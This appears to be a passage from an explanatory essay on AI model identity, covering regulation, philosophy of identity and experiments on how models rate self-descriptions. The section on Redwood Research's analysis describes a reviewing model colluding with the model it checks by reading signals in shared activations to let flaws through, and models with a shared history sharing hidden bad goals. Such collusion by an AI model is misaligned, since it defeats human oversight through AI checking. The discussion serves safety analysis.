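California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

A model can therefore become a frontier model after release. The model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then added 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold. Another 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. Under the EU's guidelines, it would be the same model throughout. An outsider that adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations could become a provider in the EU but wouldn't become a frontier developer in California, where developers must themselves have used, or intend to use,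 enough compute to pass the threshold.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore make similar changes and reach different conclusions about whether to report. The public can read each company's criteria and check whether the company follows them, although those criteria might be vague.

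### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to decide when a changed product needs another review. Most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

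The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so small differences can add up along the chain. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, back through more than five decades of earlier devices. The FDA cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery.

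A manufacturer that changes its own cleared device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance advises comparing the device with the version the agency last cleared, so that small changes made since then count together. This limits drift between clearances, but each new clearance resets the baseline for comparison.

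These rules are awkward for manufacturers who want to retrain their software often. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. For AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

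Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the program finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test set. A retrained version that finds 96% needs no new review, but a version that also detects tumours does, because the plan didn't cover that use.

Congress also addressed drift under these plans. A later device can use as its predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version the manufacturer has since changed under its plan. Repeated retraining therefore does not change the point of comparison.

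A developer could write a similar plan for R1, allowing further training as long as refusals stay above a set level and hacking scores don't rise. But the brain-scan program has one purpose and a test that measures it. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment that defines an intended purpose, so regulators have nothing comparable to judge a change against.

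## Whether there is one right answer

The EU's guidelines can treat identical files differently because the Commission drew its line to assign duties. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Glukhov argues that all model identity is likewise "a convention, not a property".

### The convention argument

Glukhov starts by noting that engineers name models, number their versions, update them and roll them back, and that the EU's AI Act requires information that makes an AI system identifiable and traceable. Engineers and regulators thus assume that a trained model is an object that can stay the same or be replaced by another. Glukhov then asks what could make a model such an object, and considers behaviour, structure and the training process.

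His premise about behaviour is that tests can show two models differ but never that they are the same, because any finite test leaves some inputs untried.

His premise about structure is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering a network's hidden units gives a huge but finite number of equivalent files, and rotation gives infinitely many. Some parts of a network use two lists of numbers only through their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The dot product of (3, 4) and (1, 2) is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is 8 + 3 = 11. Rotating both by any other angle also leaves the dot product unchanged, so the function doesn't determine which version of the numbers is the real one.

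The premise about process responds to companies that control the training pipeline through documentation, checks and audit trails, and care less about the identity of the resulting model. Glukhov accepts that this works well in practice but thinks it leaves the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to say when two training runs produce the same system, and when a deviation from the process produces an update rather than a replacement.

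He concludes that anyone who calls two models the same must state which equivalence relation they mean. Researchers should give the tolerance when they compare models, and registries should record what makes one version an update of another. Without such a statement, he would take similar scores to mean only that both models are adequate for the task.

### Unknown facts and unchosen criteria

The premise about behaviour concerns what testers can find out, and two models may behave alike on every input although nobody can prove it. Even the lack of any criterion of identity wouldn't show that there is no fact about whether two models are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing sortals (nouns like "dog" that tell us what to count), mentions philosophers who argue that there are no such criteria. Someone who agrees with them can still believe that dogs persist from one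 day to the next.

The premise about structure is too weak to support Glukhov's conclusion. The fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are three ways to write one number, which still has an identity. We can either treat equal fractions as the same or choose a standard form, such as lowest terms, and we can do either with weights. Glukhov describes the second option, which he calls a "gauge fix". For example, a rule could sort the hidden units in each layer by the size of one of their weights. He also grants that an architecture has a stable identity once we ignore trivial rewritings of it. It is hard to see why we could not likewise ignore an agreed list of neutral changes to the weights.

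Many purposes don't require a standard form, because a hash can identify the weights file itself. An auditor can compare hashes to check whether a server holds the file she tested. It doesn't matter to her that countless other files would behave the same way. This redundancy matters only to someone who wants to infer from a difference between two files that the models behave differently.

The premise about process is the most convincing because it raises a question that more information wouldn't answer. Whether Rerun comes from the same process as R1 depends on a decision about whether the random seed is part of the recipe. Similarly, someone could know the hashes of R1 and R1.1, the whole training history and every test score, and still not know whether to call them one model.

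So Glukhov is right that people choose which relation the phrase "the same model" stands for, but it doesn't follow that they choose whether the relation holds. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18 by convention, but whether a particular person has turned 18 is a matter of fact. Similarly, if a hospital's contract defines "the same model" as one with the same hash, a supplier who substitutes R1-q has broken the contract because its hash is different.

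Glukhov also suggests that there is a hierarchy of equivalence relations. Some criteria do nest this way. Two files with the same hash and architecture compute the same function (apart from rounding), and models that compute the same function agree on any set of prompts. Others don't nest, so the criteria can't all be ranked from strict to loose. Rerun matches R1's scores without sharing its pretraining run, while Outside tune shares the run without matching the scores. An exact replay has R1's hash but a different pretraining run.

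### Same product, different checkpoint

If several relations could count as sameness, two versions might be the same in one way and different in another. People often say, for example, that R1 and R1.1 are the same product but different checkpoints. On Geach's theory of relative identity, this can be literally true, and there is no further question of whether the two models are simply the same.

The British philosopher David Wiggins accepted half of this. Wiggins (1967), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, agrees that whenever someone says that a is the same as b, we should be able to ask "the same what?" He denies that different nouns can give conflicting answers, and his proof uses Leibniz's Law:

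1. Suppose that R1 and R1.1 are the same product, in the sense that R1 *is* R1.1, but are different checkpoints.
2. By Leibniz's Law, everything true of R1 is true of R1.1.
3. It is true of R1 that it is the same checkpoint as R1.
4. So R1.1 is the same checkpoint as R1, which contradicts the first step.

On his view, the noun determines what we are tracing through time, and apparent conflicts come from misreading the sentence. In one of his cases, a woman asks to see the official she saw last time and meets a different man in the same post. It is true that she saw "the same official" if the phrase refers to the post, and this doesn't imply that the two men are one person. A customer who asks for "R1" and gets an answer from R1.1 is in the same position, because the name works like a post that successive checkpoints hold.

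Wiggins also distinguishes nouns that apply to a thing throughout its existence, like "human being", from nouns that apply only for a time, like "boy". Sir John Doe, Lord Mayor of London, is no longer a boy, but he is the same human being he was as a boy. "Flagship model" is a temporary noun too, since R1 can lose the title to R2 without itself changing.

Defenders of relative identity usually reply by weakening Leibniz's Law. They then have to say which facts carry over between two things that are the same F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relative identity gives a mathematical model. Two whole numbers are congruent if their difference is a multiple of 3, as with 2 and 11. Adding 4 to both, or multiplying both by 4, gives another congruent pair. But 2 is even and 11 is odd, so evenness doesn't carry over. According to the article, philosophers have done little systematic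 work on which facts carry over in ordinary cases.

The dispute remains open. Molto (2014), in *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, finds the arguments for Geach's position inconclusive and the arguments against it unsuccessful. Nicholas Griffin concedes that nobody can prove Wiggins's theory false, but regards it as only a new way of stating the absolute view. Wiggins's account seems simpler for models, since it treats them as two checkpoints that belong to one product. A tester loses nothing by accepting it, but still has to say what carries over from one checkpoint to the other, as a relativist does. Checkpoints from the same pretraining run share the run's date and owner, but may differ in refusal rate. If two models have the same weights, they share whatever the weights alone determine, but not necessarily the effects of a system prompt.

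### An old ship and an archived copy

Sometimes even the noun doesn't settle the matter. Plutarch describes how people replaced the planks of Theseus's ship one by one, and how philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded planks. Both ships seem to have a claim to be the original, but they can't both be it, because they are two ships.

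Suppose R1's developer trains it a little every week, always serves the latest checkpoint as "R1", and keeps a copy of the original on a disk. After three years every weight has a different value. Customers think they have used R1 throughout, while an engineer who loads the original copy from the disk says that copy is R1.

Philosophers who favour the repaired ship appeal to its unbroken path through space and time. That argument supports the served model less well, because every checkpoint is a separate file and the archived file also has an unbroken history. The case for the archived copy is also stronger than the case for Hobbes's second ship, because the copy was never taken apart and rebuilt, and its numbers are exactly the original ones. The served model, however, has the name and the customers, and the developer continues to work on it.

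The encyclopedia article sketches a way to avoid choosing one answer by adding a third term, z. Two things are the same *relative to z* if neither differs from z by more than an agreed amount. This works like checking every update against a fixed version, except that the reference is part of the statement. With a tolerance of 2 points, a version that scores 83 and R1, which scores 80, are not the same relative to R1, but they are the same relative to a version that scores 81.5. The archived copy is the same as the original relative to R1, and this week's checkpoint is the same as last week's relative to last week's. These statements are compatible, but somebody has to choose z.

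### When nothing is left to find out

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that people worry too much about such choices. In one of his best-known cases, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half in a new body. Both patients wake with the original person's memories and character, so each has an equal claim to be that person. They can't both be, since there are two of them. Parfit concluded that continuity of memory and character matters here, rather than identity, and the original person has that continuity with both patients.

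Parfit also gave a less alarming example. A club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about this, we can know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club. He called such a question empty, because the two possible answers describe the same events in different words.

The question of whether R1.1 is R1 often looks empty in this way. Once a hospital knows that R1.1 descends from R1, how much further training it had, and how its answers differ on the hospital's own cases, the hospital learns nothing more from being told whether the two are the same model. Parfit's relations also work better than identity when a model branches. R1.1 and Outside tune can both inherit R1's general knowledge, and nobody has to decide which one is R1.

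Sometimes the answer matters because people have attached consequences to it. A licence may cover one model, for example, or a certificate may name one. These cases need a rule that gives exactly one answer, just as the club would need one if it had money in the bank. People can write such a rule, and they should do so before a dispute arises.

### Which similarities count

Parfit's advice to look at the relations beneath identity leaves open which ones to look at. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that claims about similarity are empty until someone says in what respects things are similar. He gave the example of luggage at an airport, where a bystander may group the bags by colour and shape, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. On this view, it is not enough to say that R1.1 is more like R1 than Student is.

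Goodman supported the point by counting shared properties. Suppose every possible group of things corresponds to a property, namely belonging to that group. The eight versions in the test family form 255 groups, leaving out the empty one. R1 and R1.1 are together in 64 of them, because each of the other six versions may be in or out (2⁶ = 64). The same is true of R1 and Student, and of every other pair. If all properties matter equally, every pair of things is equally alike. R1.1 is closer to R1 than Student is only if we decide that, say, inherited weights matter and most of the 255 properties don't.

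Some classifications are still better than others. John Dupré, a British philosopher of biology, defends pluralism, the view that there are many kinds and all of them are real. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks and gardeners don't call an onion a lily. Neither group is mistaken, because each groups plants by real similarities that matter for its purposes.

Pluralists can reject a grouping that fails to serve its purpose, despite critics' worry that pluralism permits anything. Someone could group models by the weekday of their release, classify every model correctly, and still learn nothing about which ones refuse dangerous requests. "Same pretraining run" is more useful for predicting what a model knows, and "same post-training" for predicting what it refuses. A person who needs both predictions should use both groupings.

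### Which AIs might act together

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew their distinctions for one such purpose. Developers sometimes use one AI to check another's work, and they need to know whether the two might collude. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* separates the ways two actions can come from one AI. Some of these concern the text the model is working from, its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes that text), and the reward it received in training. The table applies these distinctions to examples adapted from the post.

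| Set-up | Same weights | Same text | Same activations | Same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes code, then reviews it in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on training |
| The same, but with a new system prompt in front for the review | Yes | Mostly | No | Depends on training |
| One model plays the red and green players in a game, each with its own score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
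| Claude and GPT take turns, and trainers reward them as one player | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two copies of GPT each solve half a problem for a joint reward | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, the activations from writing the code are still available during the review, so the reviewer could pick up any signal in them to let a flaw through. Putting a new system prompt in front makes the model process everything again, so the reviewer no longer has those activations. The weights are unchanged, though, so the reviewer might still independently decide to let the flaw through.

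Shared memory, such as notes that many conversations can read, is another route. The post describes it as especially important when weights don't change during use, because notes are then the main way for knowledge or plans to develop across conversations. Training can also split one set of weights into roles. If trainers reward a model for writing working code on some prompts and for finding faults on others, and the two kinds of prompt look different, it may be useful to think of the model as two agents.

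The post gives reasons to care about shared pretraining as well. Two models with a common history are more likely to share hidden bad goals, and may find it easier to agree on signals. A developer who used R1 to check R1.1's code could truthfully say that two different models were involved, since their hashes differ, but their shared history would make that false reassurance. Student is harder to classify because it has its own pretraining run but learned from R1's answers, and the post has no category for that.

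All these relations concern how developers built and ran the systems. A reader's comment on the post proposes adding "revealed identity", which depends on whether AIs actually cooperate with each other roughly as one would with oneself. Experiments could test this, and two AIs might pass without sharing any weights.

### Personas

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may care mainly about keeping the same persona, meaning the character in which a model answers, including its manner, its apparent values and how it describes itself. Personas and weights don't correspond one to one. One set of weights can produce several personas under different system prompts, and a developer could train R1 and R2, from separate pretraining runs, to present the same one. Because a persona is a pattern of behaviour, judging whether it is still the same requires deciding how much variation to allow.

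Some researchers have asked models what they would count as the same model. *Models differ in identity propensities*, a forum post accompanying the paper *The Artificial Self* (2026), reports two experiments. In the first, a system prompt gave each of 15 models a description of what it was. The researchers then showed the model seven such descriptions under neutral labels and asked it to rate switching to each, from −2 to +2. They ran each combination ten times.

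| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its weights | +0.59 |
| The model is its character | +0.58 |
| The weights description in other words | +0.58 |
| A professional role, with little about identity | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research project | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| The weights description with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The third row matters most because it shows that the models were responding to the meaning of the descriptions and not only to their style. A complete rewording got almost the same rating.

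The second experiment had 13 models rate six possible boundaries for a model: the single conversation, the weights, all copies running at once, the family of successive versions, the character, and the model with its tools and memory. When the system prompt gave only a name and called the model an AI assistant, 11 of the 13 rated the character highest. When the prompt assigned one of the six boundaries, the models chose that boundary as their favourite 75–96% of the time. Depending on the model, the assigned description accounted for 15–55% of the variation in ratings, and the appeal of the description offered accounted for 22–55%.

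The answers therefore depend heavily on what the prompt has just told the model, and also on training. The post points out that several developers train their models to describe themselves in hedged terms, and that this training has the most influence when a model is forced to choose in a single exchange.

*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up by another researcher, weakens the evidence further. It used five models and 4,200 trials, and assigned some models self-contradictory descriptions. Coherent descriptions still got higher average ratings than their contradictory versions. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, models with a contradictory description gave that description the highest average rating. Two models, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o, did so every time and account for most of the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the contradictions and sometimes gave reasons for keeping the description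 anyway. The author worked quickly and gives no error bars, so the exact counts may not hold up. Still, if a model will endorse a description that can't be true, its endorsement of a coherent description is weak evidence that the coherent one is true.

The ratings may help predict how a model will describe itself. The experiments collected only ratings, so they don't show how a model would act if a developer announced that its weights were about to be replaced. They also don't show that a model has interests in where the boundary falls. If AI systems do have interests, which nobody has established, it would matter to them whether a developer preserved the weights, the persona or both, and deciding which to preserve would require better evidence than these ratings.

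The ratings also couldn't settle which versions are the same model. The earlier Claude models, Opus 3 and Opus 4, rated the family of successive versions notably higher than later Claude models did. If each model's own answer decided the matter, an early version could be the same model as its successor without the successor being the same model as it. Sameness wouldn't be symmetric, so nobody could use it to count models.
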